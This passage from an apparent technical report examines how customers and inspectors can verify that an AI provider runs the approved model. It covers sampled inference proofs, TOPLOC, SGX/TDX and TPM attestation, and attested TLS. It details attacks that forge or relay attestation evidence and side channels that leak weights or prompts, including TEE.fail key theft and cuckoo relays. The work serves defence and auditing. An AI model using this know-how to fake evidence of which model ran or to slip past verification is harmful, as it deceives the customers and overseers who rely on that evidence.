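TOPLOC requires the verifier to have the weights and enough hardware to run them. Cryptographic proofs can remove this requirement, but Ong and colleagues cite a system that takes 986 seconds to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small part of the computation.

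The developer first publishes the root of a Merkle tree built over the weights. For each answer, the provider builds another tree over all the activations and sends the verifier its root. The verifier then chooses a random path through the network, from an output back to the input, with one neuron in each layer. The provider reveals the weights and activations that feed into those neurons, along with the digests that connect them to the two roots. For each neuron j, the verifier checks that

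aⱼ = φ( Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ )

where aᵢ are the incoming activations, wᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is the layer's non-linear function.

If the provider used a different model, its activations should not fit the published weights, and checking a random path is likely to reveal this. In tests with ResNet-18, an image classifier, and Llama-2-7B, every path showed a difference between the approved model and the substitute. Three ways of forging activations also failed on all of the millions of paths checked.

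The method is much weaker against a small change. If an attacker alters one weight, only the neuron that uses it fails the check, because later neurons compute correctly from the wrong value they receive. Anchuri and colleagues show that a single path has at most a 1 in N chance of finding a change confined to one neuron, where N is the number of neurons in the widest layer. If that layer has 10,000 neurons, a verifier would need about 46,000 paths for a 99% chance of finding the change.

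Anchuri and colleagues say it remains an open problem to protect language models against an attacker who can choose any answer and invent activations to support it. Their method also reveals some of the weights to the verifier, which makes it less suitable for secret models. They argue that a modest chance of detection can still deter a provider who would face a large penalty.

### Choosing between them

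| Method | What the verifier must trust | What it detects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom | The enclave, its secrecy and its manufacturer | Any wrong matrix product, in every answer | At least 60% of the GPU's speed, and integer arithmetic |
| Confidential GPU | The makers of the processor and GPU, and the software in the VM | An unapproved VM or GPU, different weights at loading, and changes on the link | About 1% to 40% of throughput |
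| TOPLOC | Whoever reruns the model | A different model or prompt, but possibly not a small change | One fast run of the model for each answer checked |
| Sampled proofs | The published root of the weights | A different model, but rarely a single changed weight | Milliseconds of proving time |

A confidential GPU is the most practical choice for most cloud customers in late 2026, because it runs ordinary language models and can protect every answer. Its attestation is less convincing when the provider owns the machines and might forge it. In that case, TOPLOC adds useful evidence, because a stolen attestation key would not help a substitute model produce the right activations.

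An auditor could combine the two by sending the provider ordinary-looking test prompts and checking the answers with TOPLOC, without seeing any customer's data. This would catch a provider who had replaced the model for everyone, but not one who generated each answer with another model and then ran it through the approved one, or who changed only a few weights.

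## Which attacks break SGX, and what do they do to verification?

An attack on SGX can leak a model's weights, steal the keys that sign attestations, or change a computation inside the enclave. Leaking the weights harms their owner but leaves the integrity evidence correct. Stealing an attestation key is much worse for a verifier, because the thief can sign evidence for a model that never ran. Researchers have stolen these keys with software several times, and Intel has patched the flaws they used. In 2025, researchers stole keys from fully patched servers by attaching less than $1,000 of equipment to the memory, and Intel cannot fix this weakness with an update.

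### Leaks through page faults and caches

SGX hides an enclave's data from the operating system, but not which parts of memory the enclave uses. A malicious operating system can mark a 4-kilobyte page as missing and wait for a fault, which reveals that the enclave needed that page. This can expose a program's secrets when they determine which page it uses. For example, if a medical program runs code on one page for a positive test result and on another for a negative one, the fault reveals the result. Attackers have recovered text, images and whole cryptographic keys this way.

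Caches leak finer detail. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache that several programs share, and it reads cached data faster than data in main memory. An attacker who times memory accesses can work out which 64-byte lines the enclave has used, although the measurements are noisy.

Intel leaves the defence to developers, who are supposed to write code whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets. Developers of cryptographic libraries have done this for years, but those who write machine-learning libraries mostly haven't, because they optimize for speed.

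### Recovering weights through activation functions

In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) used this kind of leak to recover a neural network's weights from an SGX enclave. An activation function is the non-linear step that a neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Many use the exponential function, and the standard SGX version of it takes different code paths for different inputs. For example, if the input is above about 88.72, the result is too large to store and the code stops early.

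The attacker in this study controls the operating system, knows the enclave's code and can send the model any numbers. Interrupting the enclave after every instruction lets the attacker count instructions and learn which path each neuron took. Take a neuron with one input, a secret weight w and nothing else. If the code starts to stop early when the input reaches 3.2164, then

3.2164 × w = 88.72168

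and w must be about 27.58. A real neuron has several weights and a constant called a bias, so the attacker collects one such equation for each unknown and solves them together.

The main target was a small network that predicts insurance costs from 11 inputs. The attack recovered all 1,200 weights and biases in its first layer, which has 100 neurons. About 20 queries per weight brought the average error below 1%, and the search reached its limit at about 55. The paper's introduction mentions more than five decimal places of accuracy, but its results report three. After 20 queries per weight, the largest error was about 560 times the average.

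The first layer's 1,200 weights take 24,000 queries, at 20 per weight. A sample log in the paper shows 1,439 runs of the network in 953 seconds, and at that rate the layer would take a little over four hours. An earlier method, which trains a copy of the model on the original's answers, needs around 100 queries per weight and access to the output probabilities.

Deeper layers are harder to recover because the attacker cannot choose their inputs freely. Spielman and colleagues recovered the first layer of a second, smaller network but could not determine the signs they needed to solve its second layer. They did not test language models. Users of a language model send text instead of arbitrary numbers, so the same search would not apply directly.

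The best countermeasure is code that takes the same path for every input. Some libraries already contain such code by accident, because code written for fast vector instructions tends to avoid branching. PyTorch's softmax function showed no such leak on processors with these instructions, but its sigmoid function did. The softmax result is fragile, because an enclave usually has to rely on the operating system to report which instructions the processor supports. A malicious operating system could report that the vector instructions are missing, making the library use its older, leaky code.

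Other defences only make the attack harder. A service can limit the number of queries, or scale its inputs so that nobody can send huge numbers. AEX-Notify, an optional feature of recent Intel processors, stops attackers from stepping through an enclave one instruction at a time, but page faults still leak information. A program can also hide its real memory accesses among dummy ones. *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020) lists ZeroTrace as one such system, but Spielman and colleagues consider the slowdown from such methods prohibitive.

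### Why leaked weights leave an integrity check valid

These attacks reveal the weights but don't change them. The enclave still holds the approved model, so MRENCLAVE and the digest in REPORTDATA are still correct. The attacker hasn't learned the key that signs the evidence, so they cannot make a different model pass verification. A hospital that checks the evidence therefore still reaches the right conclusion, and it has lost nothing if the weights were already public.

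However, a leak can make later tampering easier. An attacker using *DeepHammer* needs to know the weights to choose which bits to flip, so keeping a model secret hinders the attack until the weights leak. Flipping the bits is still a separate attack, which repeated checks might catch.

Users can lose their privacy in the same way. In 2026, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues demonstrated TDXRay, which reconstructs users' prompts from inside an Intel TDX confidential VM. The tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table, and the host can tell from page faults and cache activity which entries the tokenizer read. The attack needs only software on the host and worked on all three generations of Xeon processors tested. A confidential GPU doesn't prevent the attack, because the tokenizer runs on the main processor before the GPU receives anything.

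Intel responded in a security announcement, *TDXRay* (2026), that developers can prevent the leak in their own software by following its side-channel guidance. Hornetz and colleagues did so for Llama 3.2's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by building a tokenizer whose memory accesses look the same for any text, and they found the slowdown acceptable. TDXRay doesn't let an attacker forge evidence, so a customer who cares only about integrity can ignore it.

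### Foreshadow, SGAxe and stolen keys

The same kind of leak is far more serious when it exposes a signing key, as transient-execution attacks have done. These attacks exploit the way a processor saves time by starting work on instructions before it has finished checking whether they are allowed. If the instructions are forbidden, the processor discards the results, but traces stay in the cache, where an attacker can measure them.

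Foreshadow, an SGX attack that researchers disclosed in August 2018, exploited how some Intel processors handled reads from pages that the page table marks as absent. The processor should stop at such a read, but affected processors briefly continued with whatever data their innermost cache held for that address, even if it belonged to an enclave. The researchers extracted the attestation key from Intel's own quoting enclave, which let them sign a valid attestation for an enclave that did not exist. Because the key belonged to the old EPID scheme, verifiers could not tell which machine's key had signed an attestation.

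Intel released microcode, the low-level software inside a processor, that clears this cache when an enclave stops running. It then fixed the flaw in the hardware of later processors. But in 2020 another attack, SGAxe, extracted attestation keys from machines that Intel's attestation service reported as fully up to date. SGAxe read enclave data as the processor moved it out of the cache through an internal buffer, a flaw that Intel also patched.

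Between an attack's discovery and its patch, a valid signature does not show that an enclave ran. A customer of an AI service can't tell from the attestation evidence whether someone has already found another flaw.

### Plundervolt and wrong arithmetic

Plundervolt, disclosed in December 2019, corrupts computations inside an enclave by lowering the processor's voltage, which some Intel processors let privileged software adjust. If the voltage drops slightly too far, the processor keeps running but occasionally makes mistakes, including in multiplications. The memory encryption doesn't detect these mistakes because the data is correct when it arrives and goes wrong only during the calculation.

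For a neural network, this means an enclave could hold the right weights and still produce wrong answers. The digest would match, and the genuine key would sign it together with the wrong answer. Even continuously checking every weight would not reveal the error. The researchers also used faulty calculations to recover encryption keys from enclaves.

Intel fixed Plundervolt with microcode and firmware updates that lock the voltage controls. The affected processors were mostly for desktops, laptops and small servers, so the attack now matters mainly as a warning that a digest of the weights doesn't show whether the processor computes with them correctly.

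### What patch status tells a verifier

A processor's provisioning certification key (PCK) changes with its patch level. Someone who stole the key from an unpatched machine can still sign with it, but the resulting quotes will be marked as out of date. According to *SGX.fail*, a survey of attacks on SGX, neither AMD's SEV nor Arm's TrustZone offered a comparable way to recover from a compromise.

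This works only if the verifier rejects old patch levels, or at least those that predate the fixes for known key-stealing attacks. The result "software hardening needed" also calls for caution, because a model server built on an ordinary machine-learning library may have no defences of its own.

The verifier also needs Intel's current revocation list. After the TEE.fail attack of October 2025, described below, its discoverers ran an automated bot that signed fake attestations with a genuine stolen key. Intel added the key's certificate to the list that November and warned verifiers to download the new version. A verifier using an older cached copy would keep accepting the fake attestations.

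TDX has more components to check. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) explains that the processor hardware, the TDX module and its loaders each have their own security version number. The assessment did not examine the SGX quoting enclave. Because that enclave signs TDX evidence, even a flawless TDX module would not guarantee trustworthy quotes.

Patches also fail to restore trust if an attacker gets the secret from which a processor derives all its keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only theft of such a secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. One flaw let the researchers run their own code on the chip's security processor, and another let that code read the seed of the chip's attestation keys. With the seed, an attacker can derive the key for a newer patch level and make an outdated machine look updated. The attack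 doesn't work on Intel chips, but SGX relies on a secret root key in the same way.

### Reading and redirecting memory traffic

The 2025 attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module, and don't need an unpatched software flaw. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues used an interposer in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* to read memory addresses, which SGX doesn't encrypt, and learn which data an enclave was using. Their paper put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, and many projects that used SGX argued that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory.

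| Attack | Memory | Processors | What the interposer does | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Third-generation Xeon, and AMD servers | Redirects memory accesses | Access to enclave memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Third-generation Xeon | Records encrypted data | SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Fifth-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 | Records encrypted data | The certification key behind SGX and TDX |

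Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM's interposer, which KU Leuven says cost less than 50 euros. The device makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so a program with access to one can reach data stored under the other. Intel's firmware checks for such duplicates at startup, but Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no hardware could detect duplicates within enclave memory while the machine runs. The interposer behaves normally during the startup check and creates the duplicate afterwards.

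According to Intel (2025), Battering RAM gives an attacker arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory. The write access is especially damaging to weight verification because an attacker could wait until the enclave has hashed the approved weights and then change chosen ones. The enclave would keep signing the approved digest with its genuine key.

WireTap's interposer only reads memory traffic. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used it to attack SGX attestation keys by matching encrypted data with its likely contents. Both attacks targeted servers with DDR4 memory, so some owners of newer machines could still hope that faster DDR5 memory would be too hard to tap.

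### From repeated ciphertext to a forged quote

*TEE.fail* ended that hope in October 2025. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a DDR5 interposer for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which a dishonest owner has. They modified the operating system to steer the data they wanted onto the memory module they were watching.

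The attack depends on recognizing repeated values. Server processors lack the counters of the original SGX, so they always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore tell when a value repeats, even without being able to read it.

That is enough to expose a signing key. To sign something, the code picks a secret one-time number, splits it into small chunks and uses each chunk to choose an entry from a table. With 4-bit chunks, the table has 16 entries. An observer who has learned what the encrypted entries look like can tell which one the code fetched, and therefore what the chunk was. Observing 64 fetches reveals a 256-bit number, and anyone who knows that number can calculate the private key from the finished signature. Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signing operation.

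The attackers took the PCK, which normally certifies the quoting enclave's attestation key. Someone with a stolen PCK can create an attestation key in ordinary software and certify it as if it came from the quoting enclave. They can then sign a quote with any MRENCLAVE and any REPORTDATA, even on a machine without an Intel processor.

A dishonest AI provider could use this against the hospital in the earlier example. It could run a cheap model on an ordinary server, take the hospital's prompt and nonce, and write the approved model's digest into a forged quote. The certificates lead to Intel, the patch level is current and the nonce is fresh, so the hospital would accept an answer from the wrong model. More frequent attestation wouldn't help, because the provider can forge every quote.

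TDX evidence fails in the same way because it relies on the same PCK. GPU evidence fails too, because a GPU signs its own report but a verifier relies on the TDX quote to show that the GPU is attached to a protected VM. With a forged quote, Chuang and colleagues could present a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They passed NVIDIA's attestation while running two applications without any protection, one of them a chat interface for a language model.

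Better protection for Intel's signing enclaves would not solve the problem, because Chuang and colleagues also extracted a private key from an application's own enclave, in a blockchain system called Secret. A model server that signs its answers with a key it created inside the enclave could lose that key in the same way. Chuang and colleagues also recovered signing keys from a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 servers. AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted data from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide that data from someone who taps the wires.

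### Intel's reply

Intel considers these attacks outside the scope of what SGX and TDX protect against, so it has not assigned Battering RAM or WireTap an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It cites a 2021 paper by Johnson and colleagues, which acknowledged that the newer memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers. A second Intel announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), extends the same position to DDR5 and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. AMD takes the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no fix.

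Intel did disclose the limit, but in a technical paper rather than in the quote itself. A customer who receives an "OK" result learns that the machine has every patch, and could reasonably conclude that the evidence is sound.

Intel also advises turning on Cryptographic Integrity Mode, which stores a short authentication code with each line of memory. This should stop simple versions of Battering RAM, because the redirected data would no longer match its code. An attacker would need a more complex interposer that also replays the codes. However, Intel offers the mode only on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, so the third-generation machines that Battering RAM broke don't have it. The mode also doesn't stop TEE.fail, which never alters the data.

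The second is to find out who controls the machine. If a customer trusts a cloud company to guard its buildings, evidence that the server belongs to that company makes an interposer unlikely.

Chuang and colleagues answer that many people use SGX and TDX because they don't want to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine in any location, as long as it passes attestation, so they depend on a protection that Intel says it never offered. Research systems often lack this protection too. Chantasantitam and colleagues, for example, exclude interposers and swapped GPUs from the attacks that PAL\*M is meant to resist.

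A real fix would need new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode cannot change the memory encryption, and the researchers expect interposers to keep working for the foreseeable future. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic.

### Proving whose machine it is

An ordinary quote shows that a processor is genuine but not who owns it. Someone who extracts a PCK from one server at home can therefore use it to impersonate a protected machine anywhere, and this will fool a verifier that accepts any up-to-date Intel processor. Intel could revoke the bot's key because the researchers used it in public, but it would get no such warning if a provider cheated in secret.

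In 2026 Intel introduced Platform Ownership Endorsements to close this gap. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines an endorsement as a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The signer can be the owner, a cloud company or a fleet manager. The machine's identifier also appears in its PCK certificate, so the verifier can check that they match. A thief who takes a key from a home server can't pass the key off as Google's, because its certificate identifies a machine that isn't endorsed as Google's. Intel announced a first tool for extracting the identifiers in the forum post *Platform Ownership Endorsements* (Benny_Intel).

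The endorsements can remain valid after an owner sells the server. Bronk and colleagues advise short validity periods because a quote does not show whether an endorsement has been withdrawn, but Intel's tool sets five years by default. If a cloud company sells a server after two years, the buyer could extract the server's key and pose as the company for the remaining three. An owner should therefore withdraw the endorsement before selling, and verifiers have to check for withdrawals.

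TEE Anchor, Sakurai's alternative, has each organization issue certificates for its own machines and publish a list of revoked certificates. It covers Intel, AMD and Arm processors and adds about 5 milliseconds to a check. Like Intel's scheme, it assumes that no attacker has physical access to the organization's servers.

The theft may also have happened before the server arrived. Elod points out in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, an unanswered question on Intel's forum, that someone could extract a key from a second-hand processor and use it years later. Sakurai suggests that organizations reset a machine's SGX identity when they install the machine. A server with several processors generates its provisioning secret during setup, so a reset can replace that secret. But the old key would still work for anyone who had copied it, so Intel would also have to revoke its certificate.

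### A cloud customer and an inspector

A hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers and other tenants can reasonably accept Intel's answer, because its attackers would have to get into a guarded building and fit a device to the right machine. The hospital should require current patches and proof that the cloud company owns the server, and should prefer a machine with Cryptographic Integrity Mode. Some risk remains from insiders. KU Leuven's researchers name maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server, and say that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

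The answer is not enough for an inspector who has to check whether a company's own servers are running the model it declared. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes these technologies as separating the party that runs a chip from the party that secures it. An interposer gives the company control over both running and securing the chip. The equipment costs far less than a single data-centre GPU, and the company's engineers can install it undisturbed. Proof of ownership makes matters worse, since it would confirm that the server belongs to the party under suspicion.

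Such an inspector needs control over physical access. It could accept quotes only from a short list of machines that it has installed and sealed. TEE Anchor could support this, because any organization, including the inspector's, can issue its certificates. Another option is an independent registry. Sakurai describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, whose members record where particular processors are. Adding a machine requires a majority vote and can involve a visit by members or tamper-evident radio tags. This takes more work than getting an owner's signature, but it doesn't rely on the owner's word.

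If the company won't allow seals or visits, an SGX or TDX quote from its servers is weak evidence about its weights. A quote can still reveal the wrong weights if the company misconfigured a server or didn't try to attack the hardware. To catch a company that did try, the inspector has to test the model's answers, for instance by rerunning some of them with TOPLOC.

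## How can TPM evidence be forged, or genuine evidence relayed?

A dishonest operator can forge a TPM quote by stealing the key that signs it or by getting false digests into the registers. An operator who can do neither can still pass off another machine's genuine quote as its own.

Some attacks on TPMs only reveal a sealed secret, such as the key to encrypted weights. That harms the owner of the weights but doesn't mislead a verifier. An attack directly defeats weight verification only if it lets a machine report a state it isn't in. The risks also depend on the kind of TPM. A discrete TPM is a separate chip, while a firmware TPM is a program that runs on a security processor, usually inside the main chip or its chipset.

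### Signing keys that leak

Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019), in *TPM-FAIL*, timed TPMs as they signed with elliptic-curve keys. As with TEE.fail, the target was the secret one-time number behind each signature, which gives away the private key. If k is that number, the TPM computes

s = k⁻¹ ( H(m) + d·r ) mod n

where m is the message, d is the private key, r comes from k, and n is a public constant. Two products signed slightly faster when k began with zeros. An attacker can therefore keep only the fastest signatures, each of which reveals a few bits of its k, and combine them mathematically to find d.

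On Intel's firmware TPM, the attack needed 78 signatures whose k began with four zero bits. About one signature in 16 has such a k, so the attack required 1,248 signatures in total, which took about four minutes to collect. On a discrete chip from STMicroelectronics, it required about 40,000 signatures and 80 minutes, although the chip had passed a certification that covers timing attacks. Moghimi and colleagues also recovered an attestation key over a network in about five hours, from a server that used the key to identify itself.

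An operator who wants its own machine's attestation key can request as many quotes as this attack needs. With the key, the operator can sign any register values, which defeats weight verification.

Intel released a firmware update for the flaw, CVE-2019-11090, in November 2019. STMicroelectronics corrected its chip (CVE-2019-16863), and the researchers confirmed the fix in September 2019. But an update doesn't revoke a key that has already been stolen, so verifiers also have to stop accepting that key.

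Attackers could exploit an earlier flaw, known as ROCA, without access to the machine. Some Infineon TPMs generated RSA keys with a recognizable structure, which let them calculate the private key from the public one.

The most complete theft of TPM secrets was from AMD's firmware TPMs. In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) disturbed the voltage of the security processor that runs the TPM and extracted a secret unique to the chip. That secret decrypts the TPM's stored data, which sits in a flash chip on the motherboard. The attack takes two to three hours of physical access. After that, the attacker can obtain anything the TPM stores later just by reading the flash chip again.

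Jacob and colleagues used the attack to reveal sealed secrets and unlock encrypted disks. They obtained the TPM's entire internal state, including the seed from which it derives its endorsement key, so the same attack should also let an attacker sign false quotes. The 2026 attack on AMD's EPYC Milan servers ran code on the same type of security processor without physical access, so firmware TPMs on such processors may also be exposed to software attacks.

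### Registers that reset while the machine keeps running

Resetting a TPM should also restart the machine. If someone can reset the TPM alone, they can extend the empty registers with approved digests, which the event log lists. In the earlier example with a base image b and weights w, extending b and then w gives the approved value P2, whatever the machine is running.

*A Bad Dream* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated a way to forge TPM evidence using sleep mode. In the S3 sleep state, a computer cuts power to its processor and most devices, so the TPM has to save its registers beforehand and restore them on waking. If the TPM hasn't saved them, some firmware starts it with cleared registers, while the operating system resumes where it stopped.

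According to INCIBE's *CVE-2018-6622* (2018), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, the flaw defeats both sealing and remote attestation, so it exposes sealed secrets and allows false reports. Black Hat's *BitLeaker* (2019) reports that the flaw affects both discrete and firmware TPMs because the fault is in the computer's startup firmware. Each manufacturer has to patch its own products, which Han and colleagues warned could take a long time. Servers rarely use this sleep state, so an owner can also turn it off.

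Someone with physical access can reset a discrete TPM by short-circuiting pins on its connection to the motherboard. A verifier that tracks the reset count in each quote can detect the reset, but the operator can claim it was an ordinary reboot.

### Exposed wires and dishonest firmware

A discrete TPM exchanges messages with the processor over wires on the motherboard. A passive eavesdropper can read a sealed key as the TPM releases it, but cannot change a quote. A device that alters the messages could replace the digest of a malicious program with an approved one before it reaches the TPM. TPM 2.0 lets software encrypt and authenticate its messages, which protects a sealed key. This protection is harder to use for the first measurements, because the firmware must first establish a key with the TPM.

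If an attacker replaces the firmware that runs first on a machine, the new firmware can send the TPM the digests of the original and then start whatever the attacker wants. The TPM's registers then hold the expected values, so the attacker can obtain a false report and unseal any secret tied to those values. Moghimi and colleagues cite software attacks from 2007 and 2013 on startup firmware and bootloaders. The best defence is for the processor to check the first firmware before running it, as some Intel servers do.

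| Assumption | Discrete TPM | Firmware TPM | Virtual TPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys stay secret | Timing leak (STMicroelectronics), weak RSA keys (Infineon) | Timing leak (Intel), theft of the full state (AMD) | Hypervisor can read the keys |
| Registers reset only with the machine | Sleep flaw, short-circuited pins | Sleep flaw | Hypervisor can rewrite the registers |
| The link to the TPM is private | Exposed wires | No exposed wires | Hypervisor carries the messages |
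| The first code is honest | Depends on the machine's firmware | Depends on the machine's firmware | Depends on the cloud provider's firmware |

A verifier worried about remote intruders can use either type of physical TPM if its firmware is current, but neither is safe against an owner with time and tools. In *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing*, Sardar (2025) asks who owns the seed behind the endorsement key of virtual TPMs on Microsoft's Azure, and who signs that key. Customers should have answers to both questions before they rely on a quote.

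### The cuckoo attack

An attacker can relay genuine evidence instead of forging it. In 2008 the computer scientist Bryan Parno described malware that forwards a user's attestation challenge to a TPM the attacker controls elsewhere and returns that TPM's reply. He called this the cuckoo attack.

An AI provider could relay genuine TPM evidence to hide its use of a cheaper model. Suppose it runs the approved model on one server and a cheaper model on a hundred others. When a verifier sends a nonce to one of the hundred, that server forwards it to the approved server and returns the quote it gets back. The signature is genuine, the nonce is fresh and the registers hold the right values, so the verifier wrongly concludes that the server it contacted has the approved weights.

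Evidence that covers the prompt and the answer limits this fraud. To get a valid quote for an answer, the provider would have to run the customer's prompt on the honest server and return the approved model's answer. A relay could still read the prompt, but it could not substitute another answer, as it could if the quote covered only the loaded weights.

Relays can also exploit evidence that ties a connection key to a TPM but not to the state of the TPM's registers. Constellation, a system for running protected clusters of cloud servers, had this flaw. According to GitLab's *GMS-2023-409* (2023), an insider at the cloud company could therefore add a machine under their own control to a customer's cluster. Version 2.5.2 fixed the flaw.

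### Diversion and relay in attested TLS

Many newer systems try to stop relays by combining attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web connections. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) did this for SGX by putting the evidence into the server's certificate, so a client could check both together. Two 2026 papers found different weaknesses in such designs.

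An ordinary TLS certificate identifies a server by name. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that attested TLS protocols check what software a server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker who controls the network can therefore divert the connection to any other server running the same protected software.

If that server is sound, the client still gets the approved model. But an attacker who has compromised one such server anywhere in the world, for example with a memory interposer, could divert customers of every other server to it. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used such an interposer to forge TDX attestation reports that September.

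Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, studied relays instead. They assumed that the client could already detect a diversion, and modelled the protocols in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol's design. They tested seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the handshake, the opening exchange in which client and server agree on keys:

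1. The client's TLS nonce
2. A separate attestation nonce from the client
3. An early exporter, a value derived from the client's opening message
4. The server's public key
5. Values 2 and 3 together
6. Values 2 and 4 together
7. Values 2, 3 and 4 together

None of the seven prevented relays. A nonce alone fails because the attacker can forward it. Adding the server's public key to the evidence helps only while the matching private key stays secret. An attacker who steals that key can forward the client's nonce to the honest server, collect evidence that contains the public key, and use the private key to complete the client's handshake. The client then sends its data to the attacker over what looks like an attested connection.

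Diversion and relay need separate fixes, although SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) treats them as one flaw. A client that confirms whose server it has reached can still accept relayed evidence.

### How serious is the flaw?

CVE-2026-33697 is a flaw in Cocos AI, a system for running AI jobs on several parties' private data. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both AMD and Intel hardware. The flaw scores 7.5 out of 10 for severity.

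Cocos AI's developers accepted the finding. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina acknowledge that their evidence isn't cryptographically tied to the TLS session. They also point out that an attacker has to intercept the connection and extract a key from protected memory. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that the problem lies in one protocol design and leaves the hardware root of trust intact. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative design, but the distinction is correct.

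However, the key could leak without an attack on the hardware. A bug in the server's code could expose it, or the operator could supply it from outside the protected machine. The key could also be guessable if it was generated from poor random numbers. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AMD Zen 5 processors that sometimes returned such numbers while reporting success.

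They also compare severity scores and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. That comparison is misleading because physical attacks such as TEE.fail have no score, however much damage they do.

The affected projects responded in different ways:

| System | Binding tested | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Nonce and server's public key | Accepted the finding and planned a stronger binding |
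| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp | Client's TLS nonce, later a nonce and public key | Still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Nonce and server's public key | Published an advisory, but still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's test code | Nonce and server's public key | Archived in July |
| Privasys | Evidence not tied to the session | Moved attestation to after the handshake in September |

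Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the evidence in Meta's system originally contained no fresh value (nonce) from the client. The auditors had good reason to ask for one, but a nonce does not stop an attacker from relaying new evidence as soon as the honest server produces it.

Contrast also accepted valid evidence from any machine with the expected software and patches. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) explains that an attacker who had extracted secrets from one machine could use them to impersonate another.

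The IETF group working on attested TLS has not settled on a replacement. One vulnerable draft was withdrawn in July 2026. In August, *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer et al., 2026) still proposed attesting during the handshake. Sardar and colleagues object that its binding includes no secret shared by the client and server, and urge developers to attest after the handshake instead.

### What evidence would have to be tied to

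Evidence is tied to a connection by including a value that only the two ends of that connection can compute. TLS produces several keys in turn, the most important of which encrypts the customer's data. Sardar and colleagues found that attestation during the handshake can at best be tied to an earlier key, because the data key depends on the completed handshake. After the handshake, the evidence can include a value that both ends derive from the final secrets. An IETF draft describes attestation at this stage, which requires the client to hold back its prompt until the check succeeds.

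This can also work without rewriting existing software. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the state of the current connection and checks the service's identity separately. Its developers tested it on a confidential VM from Hygon, a Chinese chipmaker. A machine with only a TPM benefits less, because its connection keys are in ordinary memory, where an administrator may be able to copy them.

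The evidence can also identify the machine. A verifier with a trusted list of endorsement keys or processor identifiers can reject a quote from any machine not on the list. Sakurai argues that proof of which organization owns a machine counters both diversion and relay, but assumes that keys leak only through physical attacks. Keys have also leaked through bugs and weak random numbers. A list also fails if the provider owns both the honest server and the cheating one, since both can be on it.

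Location is harder to prove. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, but the time a hardware TPM takes to produce a quote varies by far more than a millisecond. Timing therefore wouldn't reveal a relay to the next rack, or even the next city, so an inspector would still have to seal the machines it relies on.

### The signatures themselves

TPM quotes generally use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. SGX quotes and the certificates that link them to Intel use elliptic-curve signatures. A large enough quantum computer, or a mathematical advance that made these signatures breakable on ordinary computers, could let an attacker forge evidence for any machine without touching it. The SHA-256 digests of the weights would remain useful, but the signatures on them would no longer show who vouched for them.

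To protect SGX against someone who could forge Intel's RSA signature, Intel would have to change the processor's own signature check as well as the quoting software and the certificates. The processor uses RSA to check who signed an enclave, and only enclaves signed by Intel can obtain the key that certifies the quoting enclave. A forger could build an enclave that obtains this key, even if Intel had replaced the signature scheme used for quotes.

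The TPM standard already supports quantum-resistant keys, but their signatures are much larger than today's. The smallest version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's new standards, produces 2,420-byte signatures, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic curve. The new code will need careful testing for timing leaks, because certification did not catch the one in the STMicroelectronics chip.

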